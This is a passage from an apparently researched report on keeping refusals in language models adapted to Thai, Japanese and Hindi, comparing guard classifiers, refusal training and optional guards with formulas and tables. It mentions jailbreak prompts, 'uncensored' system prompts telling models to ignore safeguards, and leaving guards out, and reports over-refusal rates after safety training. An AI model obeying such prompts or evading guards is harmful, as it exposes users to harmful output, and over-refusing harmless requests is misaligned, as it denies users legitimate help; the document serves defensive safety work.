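A second filter can catch what the first one misses. Suppose an input filter and an output filter each miss 30% of harmful exchanges. If their errors are independent, only 9% (0.3 × 0.3) get past both, so the two filters would make up for an elevenfold rise in harmful answers. If they miss exactly the same exchanges, 30% still get past, and the filters would make up for only a 3.3-fold rise.

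Meta's results lie between these extremes. The table shows the share of Llama 3's violations that got past both filters, next to what the separate results for each filter would imply:

| Language | If errors were independent | Measured | If errors fully coincided |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6% | 14% | 24% |
| Hindi | 21% | 29% | 46% |
| Thai | 35% | 49% | 57% |

In Thai, the second filter helped much less than it would have if the errors were independent. Errors also overlapped heavily in Tasawong and colleagues' analysis of the best guard on SEA-SafeguardBench. When both the prompt and the reply were harmful, the guard called the prompt safe in 29% of cases and the reply safe in 41%. It called both safe in 25% of cases, compared with about 12% if the errors had been independent.

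One likely cause is that the same guard filters both prompts and replies, and classifies the reply largely by the prompt. The calibration study replaced replies with a single blank space, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank an average 63% chance of being safe after a safe prompt, but only 16% after an unsafe one. An output filter like this will tend to pass a harmful reply whenever the input filter has passed the prompt.

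Training data can cause the same fault. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an output guard first trained on 478,532 replies. Nearly 98% of the unsafe ones were harmful from the first word, so the guard could do well without reading further. After this training, it judged both replies correctly in only 13.9% of matched pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe reply to the same prompt.

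Lenin and colleagues trained the guard further on 106,043 replies that targeted its errors. About half were safe, and in half of the unsafe ones the harm began partway through. They then averaged the guard's weights from before and after this training. The guard's mean F1 on six English tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6, with 38% fewer false positives. The improvement is especially relevant to adapted models with weakened refusals, because they may open with a warning and then answer anyway. The main guard is for English, but another version covers 17 languages.

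The guard and the adapted model may also make the same errors when a developer builds the guard from the adapted model's own family, as with Ricoh's guard and the two smaller SEA-Guard models. Tasawong and colleagues also used another SEA-LION model to write SEA-Guard's training prompts. If a Swallow chat model doesn't recognise a Japanese slang word for a drug, it may answer a question about buying the drug, and a guard built on Swallow may let the question through for the same reason.

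This is an inference, and no study appears to have measured it. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, gives it some indirect support by finding that a guard's accuracy depends on the size and abilities of the model underneath. Llama Guard 3's low score on Llama 2's replies is weak evidence for it, because a guard built on Mistral also did worst on those replies. A simpler explanation is that Llama 2 gave few harmful replies, which lowers F1 even for an equally good guard.

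Sharing a family with the model could also help the guard, since local training teaches it the slang. To find out which effect is larger, a developer could run one guard from the model's family and one from another family on the same harmful answers and count how many each misses.

### Harmless prompts blocked along the way

A guard can meet the break-even target and still block too many harmless prompts to be practical. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 prompts, 50 of them harmful, and its input filter has 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate. The filter blocks 40 harmful prompts and 199 harmless ones (2% of the other 9,950), or about five harmless prompts for each harmful one.

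The ratio is worse if we count harmful answers prevented, because the model would have refused many of those 40 prompts anyway. An adapted model with a c1 of 25% would answer 12 or 13 of the 50 harmful prompts. With a catch rate of 80%, the guard stops 10 of those answers, so it blocks about 20 harmless prompts for each harmful answer it prevents. That may be acceptable for stopping instructions for bank fraud, but probably not for stopping a rude joke.

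The official model turns away some harmless prompts too, so the fair comparison is between whole systems. Meta reported how much Llama Guard 3 increased Llama 3's false refusals, relative to the model's own rate:

| Language | Input filter | Output filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +95% | +25% | +102% |
| Hindi | +60% | +14% | +62% |
| Thai | +37% | +8% | +39% |

If Llama 3 refused 2% of harmless Thai prompts by itself, both filters together would raise that to about 2.8%. In Thai, the output filter stopped 39% of harmful answers, compared with 43% for the input filter, but added only about a fifth as many false refusals. A developer whose model has lost few refusals could use only an output filter and avoid most of the false refusals that using both would add.

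### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its filter

The most detailed test of a whole system is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, also published in *Nature*. The paper compares R1 alone with R1 behind the "risk control system" that DeepSeek uses in its own service.

That system first checks the user's message for words on a fixed list. If it finds one, it sends the message and the reply to another DeepSeek model, V3, with 11 written safety standards, and uses V3's verdict to decide whether to withdraw the exchange. V3 never reviews messages without a listed word, so the list limits what the system can catch.

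DeepSeek wrote 560 risky questions in Chinese and translated them into English. GPT-4o sorted each reply into one of three groups: unsafe, rejected, or safe and informative. In a second test, DeepSeek combined the questions with jailbreak instructions, which are texts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. The results were:

| System | Unsafe, plain questions | Rejected, plain questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Rejected, jailbreaks |
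|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

V3 and R1 share a base model but were trained differently afterward, so they roughly parallel an official chat model and an adapted one. To bring R1 down to V3's unfiltered level, the filter had to catch 30% of R1's unsafe replies to plain questions and 58% of its unsafe replies to jailbreaks. It caught 66% and 95%. But when both models had the filter, R1 still gave more unsafe replies than V3.

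The higher catch rate on jailbreaks shows that the same filter can have a different r on different text. R1 complied with most of the jailbreaks, so many of its unsafe replies may have been easy to recognise. The jailbreak texts may also have contained more of the listed words.

The filter's catch rate also varied by type of harm. On plain questions to R1, it was 77% for illegal activity, 60% for physical, psychological and other harm to people, 59% for ethical issues and 54% for discrimination. A developer should therefore calculate the break-even point separately for each type.

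The filter also removed some good answers. R1's share of safe and informative replies to plain questions fell from 69.2% to 64.2%. All the questions were about risky subjects, so the test doesn't show how often the filter would interrupt ordinary users.

DeepSeek then tested the models in 50 languages, using a score that drops one point for each percent of replies that are unsafe and a fifth of a point for each percent that are rejected. With the filter, R1's score rose from 79.0 to 86.7 in Thai, from 74.6 to 86.4 in Japanese and from 73.0 to 85.8 in Hindi. If R1 rejected questions in these languages about as often as in Chinese and English, the filter caught 60% to 67% of the unsafe replies in each.

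That would make up for a rise of about two and a half to three times. But the reviewer, V3, has 671 billion parameters, far more than any guard made for these languages, and DeepSeek designed both the filter and the test. A small guard on a company's own server may not do as well.

### What a test of an adapted model would need

So far, published tests of Thai and Japanese models each leave out part of the comparison. Ukarapol and colleagues ran Thai models on ThaiSafetyBench without a filter, and most studies of guards use prompts and replies from existing datasets.

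The closest Japanese example is a trial by the telecommunications company NTT Docomo Business. In *chakoshi Fine*, Arai, Matsui and colleagues (2026) describe a new version of their guard that combines several kinds of filter, including a word list, an encoder that finds personal data and two models based on Gemma 3. They had 120 people do seven office tasks with a chatbot, and half the participants used a version with the guard.

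Both groups got 94% of the tasks right, and the group with the guard was slightly faster, at 117 seconds per task against 128. The guard had a 2% false positive rate, so these results are evidence that a rate that low need not get in the way of ordinary work. One task tested whether the guard would stop a password leak, and it did 98% of the time. Arai and colleagues don't report how often the chatbot leaked the password without the guard, so we can't calculate a catch rate. They also don't name the chatbot's underlying model.

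A Thai developer could run the missing test with public models, comparing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the 8-billion-parameter Typhoon 2, each with and without Typhoon2-Safety. The harmful requests could come from the public ThaiSafetyBench prompts, excluding those taken from Typhoon 2's safety data. The developer would also need a few thousand ordinary Thai prompts to count false alarms, and a record of which harmful answers got past the input filter, the output filter or both.

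## Training refusals back into the adapted model

A developer can train an adapted model to stop giving harmful answers instead of filtering them. The Japanese project LLM-jp cut harmful answers from one of its models by about two thirds with fewer than 1,500 hand-written examples, and by about nine tenths after a second round of training. This protection comes with every downloaded copy and adds nothing to running costs, but the training usually also makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

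Little of the evidence comes from models adapted to new languages. LLM-jp trains its models from scratch, and most research on protecting refusals during further training uses tasks such as mathematics. One method has been tried on new languages, but its developers checked safety only in English.

### Two ways to teach a refusal

Supervised fine-tuning is the instruction tuning described earlier, with harmful prompts mixed in whose correct reply declines or answers with care.

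Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses two replies to each prompt, one better and one worse. It compares the model's probabilities with those from before the training, and tries to increase this margin:

margin = log(new probability of better reply / old probability) − log(new probability of worse reply / old probability)

Suppose training raises the model's probability of giving a refusal from 2% to 4% and lowers its probability of giving a harmful answer from 4% to 1%. The refusal is then twice as likely as before and the harmful answer a quarter as likely, so the margin is log 2 − log ¼, or log 8. DPO trains the model on what to avoid as well as what to write, whereas supervised tuning covers only what to write.

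### What AnswerCarefully changed

LLM-jp's hand-written examples come from AnswerCarefully, the dataset behind the Japanese safety ratings described earlier. It has 1,800 questions, each with a reference answer. People wrote the questions, partly so that anyone could use them to make Japanese models safer without being bound by a commercial model's terms (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, *AnswerCarefully*, 2025). About 27% of the items involve something specific to a culture, though the team had not asked for this.

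Some reference answers are plain refusals. When a user asks for the most painful way to kill someone, the answer is that murder is a crime and the assistant can't help. Others explain more, as when a user asks the assistant to spread news of the prime minister's death and the answer is that the government would announce a real death and a false report could be a crime.

The team kept 336 questions for testing and used the other 1,464 to tune a 13-billion-parameter LLM-jp model, along with about 132,000 general examples. GPT-4 scored the answers on the five-point scale described earlier:

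| Tuning data | Harmful answers | Safe and useful answers | General usefulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General examples only | 44.5% | 43.6% | 3.64 |
| With AnswerCarefully | 27.4% | 59.5% | 3.84 |
| With AnswerCarefully, copied 16 times | 15.3% | 71.9% | 3.81 |

The model became much safer without becoming less useful in general. But the test and training questions come from the same project and cover the same 56 categories, so the gain may be smaller on other harmful requests.

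### Preference training for the 172-billion-parameter model

LLM-jp's next models were trained on far more general data (651,713 examples), so the 1,464 safety examples made up only about 0.2% of the total. In *日本語大規模言語モデルの有用性と安全性の両立に向けたチューニング手法の検証* ("Testing tuning methods to make Japanese large language models both useful and safe"), 勝又, 児玉 and 宮尾 (Katsumata, Kodama and Miyao, 2025) tried copying the safety examples up to 1,024 times. They then applied DPO to the model trained with 16 copies.

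For the DPO data, the team had a language model write 2,000 prompts for each of the 56 categories, or 112,000. Filtering for relevance, form and harmfulness left 20,868. The team paired better replies from two models built with safety in mind with worse replies from two models built without it, giving four pairs per prompt. After a classifier and some fixed rules removed doubtful pairs, 67,853 remained. The team added 29,071 pairs for usefulness, with better replies from Qwen2.5 32B Instruct and worse ones from a much smaller model.

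They asked each test question five times:

| Model and tuning | Harmful answers | Questions with at least one harmful answer | General usefulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, no safety examples | 18.5% | 37.8% | 6.14 |
| 13B, one copy | 17.5% | 41.4% | 6.07 |
| 13B, 4 copies | 7.1% | 23.2% | 6.04 |
| 13B, 16 copies | 5.9% | 18.2% | 6.20 |
| 13B, 16 copies, DPO for safety | 2.6% | 7.1% | 5.99 |
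| 13B, 16 copies, DPO for safety and usefulness | 2.0% | 6.3% | 6.05 |
| 172B, 16 copies | 4.0% | 11.6% | 6.10 |
| 172B, 16 copies, DPO for safety and usefulness | 1.7% | 4.8% | 6.36 |

One copy, equal to 0.2% of the general data, made little difference, but four copies, or 0.9%, cut harmful answers by more than half. A single copy may have worked in the earlier experiment because it was about 1% of the general data. Beyond 16 copies, the gains were small and uneven.

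Adding the usefulness pairs made the 13-billion-parameter model slightly safer as well as more useful. On a test question about whether a herbal medicine can make people younger, the 172-billion-parameter model gave an evasive answer after safety DPO alone. After DPO with both kinds of pairs, its answer explained the evidence and suggested seeing a doctor.

These results show how well the method works in Japanese, but not how well it repairs an adapted model, because LLM-jp's models had no refusals from an upstream model to lose. Developers who adapt a base model do instruction tuning at the same point as LLM-jp, so they could probably use the same data the same way. They could also have the official chat model write some of the better replies, if it refuses well in the target language.

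### Harmless questions that sound harmful

The usefulness scores above come from MT-Bench, which covers ordinary tasks such as writing and extracting information. A model could do well on it and still refuse a novelist's question about poison. *DPOを用いた日本語LLMの安全性向上* ("Improving the safety of Japanese LLMs with DPO"; 勝又, 2025) acknowledges that other researchers found that two of LLM-jp's 13-billion-parameter models refused too many borderline questions. According to 鈴木 (2026), the AnswerCarefully team released a test for this problem in February 2026, but it has only 85 questions.

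A guard can help train a model to refuse more selectively. 新井's *GuardrailモデルとRewardモデルを用いたllm-jp-4-8bの安全性アライメント* ("Safety alignment of llm-jp-4-8b with guardrail and reward models") used a guard to judge the replies of a newer LLM-jp model during training. When the model earned points only for replies the guard classified as safe, it learned to refuse 21.4% of harmless requests phrased like attacks.

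新井 then added a second model that scored the quality of each reply from −20 to 20, and adjusted the scores so that an unsafe reply got −20, a refusal of a harmful question got at least 15, and a refusal of a harmless one got no more than −8. The attack success rate fell from 15.0% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests stayed at 2.0%. The method follows *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, in which a reward from the guard alone also produced a model that refused far too much. In that report, a combined reward raised the safety score of Qwen3 4B from about 60 to over 97.

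A developer who already has a good guard for Thai or Hindi could use it this way to put some of its protection into the model's weights. The model would probably learn the guard's mistakes too, and the guard would then add less as a filter, since the model would already have learned to avoid what the guard flags.

### Protecting refusals during further training

Developers who start from an instruct model can try to keep its refusals while they train it. In *Unforgotten Safety* (December 2025), Alssum, Itani and colleagues compared six methods for doing this. They first trained Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on mathematics, film reviews or Python code. After ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, 66.0% of attacks on the model succeeded.

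The method they recommend, dark experience replay (DER), reduced this to 0.5%. It stores some safety prompts together with the scores the safe model gave to each possible next token. During the new training, the model incurs a penalty when its scores on those prompts move away from the stored ones:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × (current scores − stored scores)²

The number λ sets how much weight the old behaviour gets in training. The team stored only 250 safety examples for 5,000 mathematics examples. The model solved 22.0% of mathematics problems, compared with 24.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Merging the models from before and after the training was less effective, and 16.0% of attacks still succeeded. DER also did well on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, but none of the experiments involved learning a language.

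DER made the model refuse more harmless prompts. In a harder test, where harmful examples made up a tenth of the mathematics data, the model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated two things that a developer can do with stored safety prompts: train the model on written refusals and harmless answers, or make it match its own original scores, as DER does. They fine-tuned two instruct models on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, mixing 500 safety examples into each set of 5,000. The table shows attack success rates, followed by the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused:

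| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1%, 4.8% | 5.8%, 4.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6%, 2.8% | 38.3%, 3.5% |
| With written refusals and answers | 1.0%, 28.0% | 1.2%, 24.9% |
| Matching the original scores | 46.7%, 7.9% | 4.9%, 4.5% |
| Both | 7.1%, 17.3% | 1.4%, 10.5% |

Matching the original scores kept Llama about as safe as before, with no extra refusals on XSTest, but it also kept most of Mistral's harmful behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 25% of harmful prompts in Japanese. A developer who matched that model's Japanese behaviour would preserve this weakness, and would need written refusals in Japanese to make the model safer.

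Mistral trained on written refusals refused 66.4% of a harder set of harmless prompts, up from 13.0%. Its scores on the three new tasks barely changed, so a developer who measured only those would have missed the extra refusals. In the version that used both methods, raising the share of harmless stored examples from 30% to 50% lowered refusals on this set by 11 to 15 points.

Only one task here was in German, and the safety tests were in English. *SafeAnchor* (2026), another method for training on several subjects in turn, kept 93.2% of Llama 2 7B Chat's original safety score, while simply mixing in safety data kept about 71%.

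### The one test on new languages

Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to national model building, in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*. They continued pretraining the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 Instruct, an open model, on 200 million tokens each of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. Nepali is an Indic language written in the same script as Hindi.

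Before training, the method runs 500 of the model's original instruction examples through it to find the weights that are large and receive strong signals. It then freezes the most important half of the columns in each weight matrix and trains the rest. On a set of English safety tests, the smaller model averaged 85.1 out of 100 originally, 79.7 after ordinary continued pretraining, and 85.0 after training with the columns frozen. The larger model's scores were 82.1, 73.7 and 80.5, respectively.

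The frozen models learned the new languages about as well as the others. Training on plain text in a new language weakened instruct models' safety by about 5 to 8 points here, much less than the worst drops from fine-tuning. The drop could be larger after training on the billions of tokens that projects such as Typhoon use, or in the new language itself, where the team did not test safety.

### Passing safety from one model to another

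Developers could also start with a model whose refusals are harder to erase. Shang, Zhang and colleagues tried to create one by distillation in *Can Native Safety Travel?* (October 2026). Their teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had rewritten harmful web pages as safer text, refusals and educational articles before pretraining it. The student wrote its own replies to safety prompts, and training moved its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's. Training on the student's own replies corrects mistakes that the teacher might never make.

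The team then fine-tuned the students on mathematics and compared them with models that had received only ordinary safety training:

| Student | Attack success rate, ordinary safety training | Attack success rate, distillation |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.7% | 11.9% |

The students stayed far more capable than the teacher but were less safe. The teacher's rate after the same fine-tuning was 0.8%. The benefit was smallest for the 8-billion-parameter model, the size closest to many national models, and on one of the four safety tests that model did slightly worse than the model it was compared with. For the smallest student, the advantage disappeared when a fifth or more of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

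Shang and colleagues did not test language adaptation. If refusals trained with their method last through it, an upstream company could do the distillation once and every national project would benefit. For now, a team working on Thai or Japanese has better reason to add refusals after continued pretraining than to rely on earlier refusals persisting.

### Retraining compared with guarding

Refusal training can be measured by catch rate, as guards were in the previous section. LLM-jp reduced harmful answers from 18.5% to 5.9% by training on 16 copies of AnswerCarefully, which is equivalent to a guard that stops 68% of them. Adding DPO raised the figure to 89%. Meta's guard stopped 51% of Llama 3's harmful answers in Thai and 71% in Hindi. The tests differ too much for a precise ranking, but good refusal training can evidently prevent as large a share of harmful answers as a typical guard.

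| | Refusal training | Separate guard |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cost | A training run for each new model | Little for a published guard, a training run for a new one |
| Safety data | 1,464 examples for LLM-jp's first stage, 67,853 pairs for its second | None for a published guard, 235,671 examples for Typhoon2-Safety |
| Too many refusals | Needs more training to correct | Developer can change the threshold |
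| Running cost | None | An extra model checks each prompt or reply |
| After download | Stays in the weights, though more training can weaken it | Works only where someone runs it |

Refusal training can need fewer examples than training a guard, but the examples have to be good. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) notes that collecting such data is expensive and often requires selecting it by hand. Japanese developers can use AnswerCarefully for free, while a Thai or Hindi team may have to write its own examples or adapt translated ones.

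Larger guards need more memory to run. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-parameter chat model needs about 16 gigabytes. A guard the size of Arai and colleagues' chakoshi, built on Gemma 2 9B, adds another 18, whereas Typhoon2-Safety adds only about 0.6.

### When to use both, and when a guard is enough

A developer who publishes weights has good reason to both train refusals into the model and provide a guard classifier. The model can refuse part of a request and explain why, and the guard can catch some of the harmful answers it still gives. Even after training on 16 copies of the AnswerCarefully dataset, LLM-jp's 13-billion-parameter model gave at least one harmful answer in five tries to 18% of the test questions. A user could regenerate answers until a harmful one appeared, but an output filter would check every attempt. The guard can also cover a new type of fraud while the developer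 prepares the next training run.

Lack of hardware is a weak reason for the original developer to skip refusal training. A team that has trained a model on billions of tokens usually has enough compute to tune it on a few thousand more examples, especially with LoRA. The team may still lack the safety data or the people to check the results.

Using a guard alone is easier to justify for a small team that downloads a finished model. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes before training starts, and the team may not have the general instruction data needed to keep it useful. Rushed training could produce a model like the Mistral version that refused two thirds of the harder harmless prompts. The team could try a chat vector, which needs little computing, but would still have to test the result. A published guard is easier to install, adjust and remove. On a server the team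 controls, it can be a reasonable substitute if tests on the team's own model show that it catches enough harmful answers without blocking too many ordinary requests.

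## What follows when users can leave the guard out

A team can install a guard only on its own servers. Someone who downloads the weights to get harmful answers can leave the guard out, but it can still protect a bank's customers, who have no access to the weights and can't switch it off. Whether the guard makes up for lost refusals across all users depends on the share of harmful prompts that pass through it. Suppose the official model answers 10% of harmful prompts, the adapted model answers 25%, and the guard catches 80% of the harmful answers. Three quarters of all harmful prompts would then have to pass through the guard to bring the overall rate back to 10%. No published study appears to have measured that share for a national model, and the indirect evidence gives little reason to think it is that high.

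### Three forms of delivery

A guard is most loosely tied to its model when it is a separate download. SCB 10X announced Typhoon2-Safety as a "preview" that checks users' input and gives alerts about unsuitable content. The download page for one of the chat models, *Llama3.1-Typhoon2-8B*, has sample code for running the model, serving it to other people and connecting it to software tools, but none of the samples loads the guard. A developer who copies them gets only the model, with what SCB 10X calls "some level of guardrails". The collection page for the next generation, *Typhoon 2.5*, lists four language models and no guard.

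SEA-Guard is also a separate download. The largest version is available through an online service, according to AI Singapore's *Model Card for Gemma-SEA-Guard-12B-2602* (2026), which saves developers the cost of running it themselves. Their software still has to send each prompt or reply to the service, so they can leave this guard out as easily as a downloaded one.

A developer can instead build the guard into a product. Ricoh's Japanese sales company has sold a starter kit for running a language model on a company's own premises since April 2025, and in August 2025 Ricoh announced that the kit would include its guard as standard. The buyer's administrators may be able to turn the guard off, but the employees who use the chatbot probably can't. In May 2026, Ricoh also released the guard as a free download, explaining that few guards were practical for Japanese businesses. More developers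 can now use it, but they have to install it themselves.

Users have the hardest time leaving out a guard on a hosted service, where the operator runs both the model and the filter. According to Replicate's *Safety checking*, the company turns on a safety checker for images that people generate through its website. DeepSeek similarly filters its reasoning model R1 on its hosted service, but anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filter.

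Japanese researchers see the separation between guard and chat model as a strength. Kaneko lists among the advantages of guards that developers can attach one guard to various models and detach it again. Arai and colleagues made this a design requirement for chakoshi, which works with any chat model and could also screen messages between people. But because the chat model doesn't depend on a particular guard, users can also run it without one.

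### The argument that an optional guard protects no one

A critic could argue as follows:

1. A guard stops harm only where it runs.
2. Whoever runs the model decides whether the guard runs.
3. People who want harmful output will leave the guard out.
4. People who don't want harmful output don't need a guard.
5. An optional guard therefore protects no one.

Premises 1 and 2 are true of any downloaded model, and premise 3 is very plausible. Premise 4 is false, for two reasons. First, people can get harmful replies they didn't want, as when a user asked a Japanese model about cholesterol and got a false answer. Second, the person who runs a model is often not the person who types the prompts. For example, a bank may want no harmful output, but some of its customers may try to get it.

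### A fraudster with a copy of the weights

A fraudster who wants a message that appears to come from a bank can run the adapted model at home. Even a guard with perfect recall would make no difference, because the fraudster has no reason to install it. If adaptation has also removed the model's refusal of such requests, the fraudster gets the message on the first try.

A defender of optional guards can reply that refusals in the weights can't be relied on to stop a determined and capable person either. According to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026), researchers defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested.

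A model with good refusals still declines the fraudster's request from the moment of download, and getting around those refusals takes some effort, whereas a model with weak refusals and an optional guard complies unless someone acts to prevent it. This difference probably matters most for people who are merely curious or briefly angry, since they may give up at the first refusal.

The effort is also smaller than it used to be, because one person's work can serve many others. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original repositories of models with their safeguards removed and 8,164 redistributions. These totals don't show how many of the models write fluent Thai, Japanese or Hindi. Someone who needs a convincing message in Thai may have far fewer models to choose from than someone who needs one in English, so refusals in a good Thai model could still be an obstacle.

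### A student who copies the sample code

A student with no particular view about filters might try a Thai model by copying SCB 10X's sample code or by using Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own computer, which offers the 8-billion-parameter Typhoon 2 by itself. Either way, the student gets no guard. If the student later asks about mixing medicines or mentions self-harm, the only protection against a harmful answer is the model's own training.

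For this user, the default matters more than anything else about the guard. SCB 10X could easily change that default for people who copy the model's example code. Typhoon2-Safety takes up little memory, and SCB 10X already publishes working code for it on a separate page. Adding that code to the model's example would give these people a guard without their having to think about it. It wouldn't reach people who use Ollama, which doesn't run the example code, whereas refusals in the model's weights would reach both groups.

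### A bank that wants protection

The bank's customers can't leave the guard out because they reach the model only through the bank's app. In this setting, how well the guard can replace the lost refusals depends on its catch rate.

The bank has to leave the guard on and make sure nobody can reach the model without going through it. If the guard runs inside the app while the model's server accepts requests from anywhere, an outsider can skip the guard by sending prompts straight to the server.

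A bank that guards its chatbot well still can't stop a fraudster from downloading the same model and running it without the guard. The guard protects the bank's customers from bad answers and the bank from misuse of its own system, but it does much less to protect the people who might receive the fraudster's messages.

### How much of the use has to be guarded

The break-even formula for a guard assumed that every copy of the adapted model had one. To drop that assumption, let p be the share of harmful prompts that go to copies with a working guard. As before, c0 and c1 are the shares of harmful prompts that the official and adapted models answer, and r is the guard's catch rate. Guarded copies answer c1 × (1 − r) of the harmful prompts they receive, and the others answer c1. The average over all copies is:

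average rate = p × c1 × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × c1 = c1 × (1 − p × r)

This is no higher than the official model's rate when:

p ≥ (1 − c0 / c1) / r

With rates of 10% and 25%, the top of the fraction is 60%. A guard that catches 80% must then cover 60/80, or 75%, of harmful prompts:

| Harmful prompts that go through the guard | Average rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 15% |
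| 75% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

Even a guard that caught every harmful answer would have to run on 60% of harmful prompts. Meta's guard caught 71% of harmful answers for Llama 3 in Hindi, and at that rate it would have to run on 85% of harmful prompts. It caught 51% in Thai, where running it on every harmful prompt would not be enough.

DeepSeek's figures give a real example. To bring R1's average down to the unfiltered rate of V3, DeepSeek's other model, the filter would have to cover about 46% of risky plain questions and 61% of those combined with jailbreak instructions. Both targets are below 75%, because the loss to make up was smaller for the plain questions and the filter was very good at catching the jailbreaks.

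An average can also hide large differences between users. When the guard covers exactly 75% of harmful prompts, the guarded copies answer 5% of the harmful prompts they receive and the unguarded copies answer 25%. The bank's customers are then better protected than they would be with the official model, and the student is less protected.

The average rate depends on the share of harmful prompts that guarded services handle, which may be much lower than their share of users or of all prompts. Suppose guarded services handle 90% of all prompts but only 30% of the harmful ones, because people who want harmful answers tend to run their own copies of the model. The average rate is then 25% × (1 − 0.3 × 0.8), or 19%. A developer who used the 90% figure would calculate 7% and wrongly conclude that the guard had more than made up for the lost refusals.

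The target also changes because refusals can be lost. Suppose 10 of every 100 harmful prompts would go to copies without refusals whichever model people started from. Those prompts would get much the same answers either way, so they don't affect the comparison. The guard then has to cover 75% of the other 90, or about 68 of the original 100. The defender's reply is therefore partly right, but the target falls only in proportion to the share of harmful prompts that go to such copies.

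### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

The best-known optional guard is the classifier that Stability AI released with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022 to block offensive or unwanted images. According to ActuIA, a French trade publication, the package included the classifier by default, but users could disable it. Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed addition to the model's documentation, states that the model is intended to be used with the classifier.

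Stable Diffusion users thus started with more protection than people who copy SCB 10X's sample code, because the checker ran unless they took steps to avoid it. Many evidently did. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), the first generation of Stable Diffusion models (1.x) became the main tool for making sexual images of people without their consent.

Some people also left the checker off with good intentions. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) describes research on making the generator produce fewer inappropriate images. The researchers did not use the built-in checker because its false positive rate was too high for their work, although they considered it suitable for warning users and hiding images.

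Their choice shows that raising the catch rate can lower the guarded share. Suppose a developer makes a guard stricter, which raises its catch rate from 80% to 90%. The extra false alarms lead some operators to switch it off, and the guarded share of harmful prompts falls from 75% to 60%. In the earlier example, the average rate of harmful answers would rise from 10% to 11.5%.

Stable Diffusion's checker was not very accurate either. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) found that it flagged only 40% of the images that people had marked as unsafe, partly because it mainly checks for sexual content and misses violence. At that rate, even if every user ran the checker, it would offset only about a 1.7-fold rise in harmful images.

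In November 2022, Stability AI instead filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Users protested, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*. A moderator of one online community argued that nobody restricts what an artist can draw with a brush. The protests suggest that users found this change harder to bypass than the optional checker.

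Later use is consistent with this. *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports that searches for "nsfw", "nude" and "naked" returned at least 179,345 results for Stable Diffusion 1.x but only 128 for 2.x. They returned more than 300,000 for SDXL, a later Stability AI model that also comes with a checker.

Some of this gap may reflect how widely each model was used. The Decoder reports that users had other complaints about version 2, including that prompts naming particular artists no longer worked as before. Filtering training data also goes further than teaching refusals, because a model that has seen few sexual images can't draw them well, while a language model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. Many people want sexual images for no criminal purpose, so more people had a reason to disable this checker than would want to disable a fraud filter. The comparison is good evidence that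 an optional filter does little to stop people who want what it blocks, but it doesn't show what share of Thai or Japanese users would leave out a text guard.

### Models on open servers

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* gives some idea of what language models people run themselves. In 293 days of scanning, SentinelLABS and the security company Censys found 175,108 publicly reachable computers in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for running language models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so their owners had changed a setting, perhaps without realising what it exposed.

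The models were closely related to those that national projects adapt. Llama was the most common family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. National models were not counted separately.

The researchers found at least 201 computers, about 0.1% of the total, with a standard "uncensored" system prompt, an opening instruction that tells the model to ignore its safeguards. This count is a minimum because many system prompts were not visible. According to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026), the researchers could read the prompts for roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. The share could be higher or lower among models whose prompts were hidden.

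Most of the visible prompts did not look harmful, so many of these operators may resemble the student more than the fraudster. If so, better defaults could reach more of them than better guards, which they don't install. But the scan covered only computers open to the internet, so it would miss a fraudster running a model on a laptop, as well as a bank that keeps its model off the open internet.

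The survey also did not measure how many operators run a separate guard. A guard inside an app would be hard to detect from outside, and anyone contacting the model's server directly would bypass it. SentinelLABS recommends protecting such servers with the same authentication, monitoring and network controls as other internet-facing systems. A company's guard depends partly on those controls, because they help stop users from reaching the model without it.

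When Reuters asked Meta about developers' responsibility for abuse of their open models, a spokesperson declined to answer but pointed to the company's protection tools for Llama developers. Such tools can help a bank, but not a student who never hears of them or a fraudster who has no reason to use them.

### Download counts

If most people who downloaded a chat model also downloaded its guard, that would be weak evidence of a high guarded share. The published counts are much lower for guards than for chat models:

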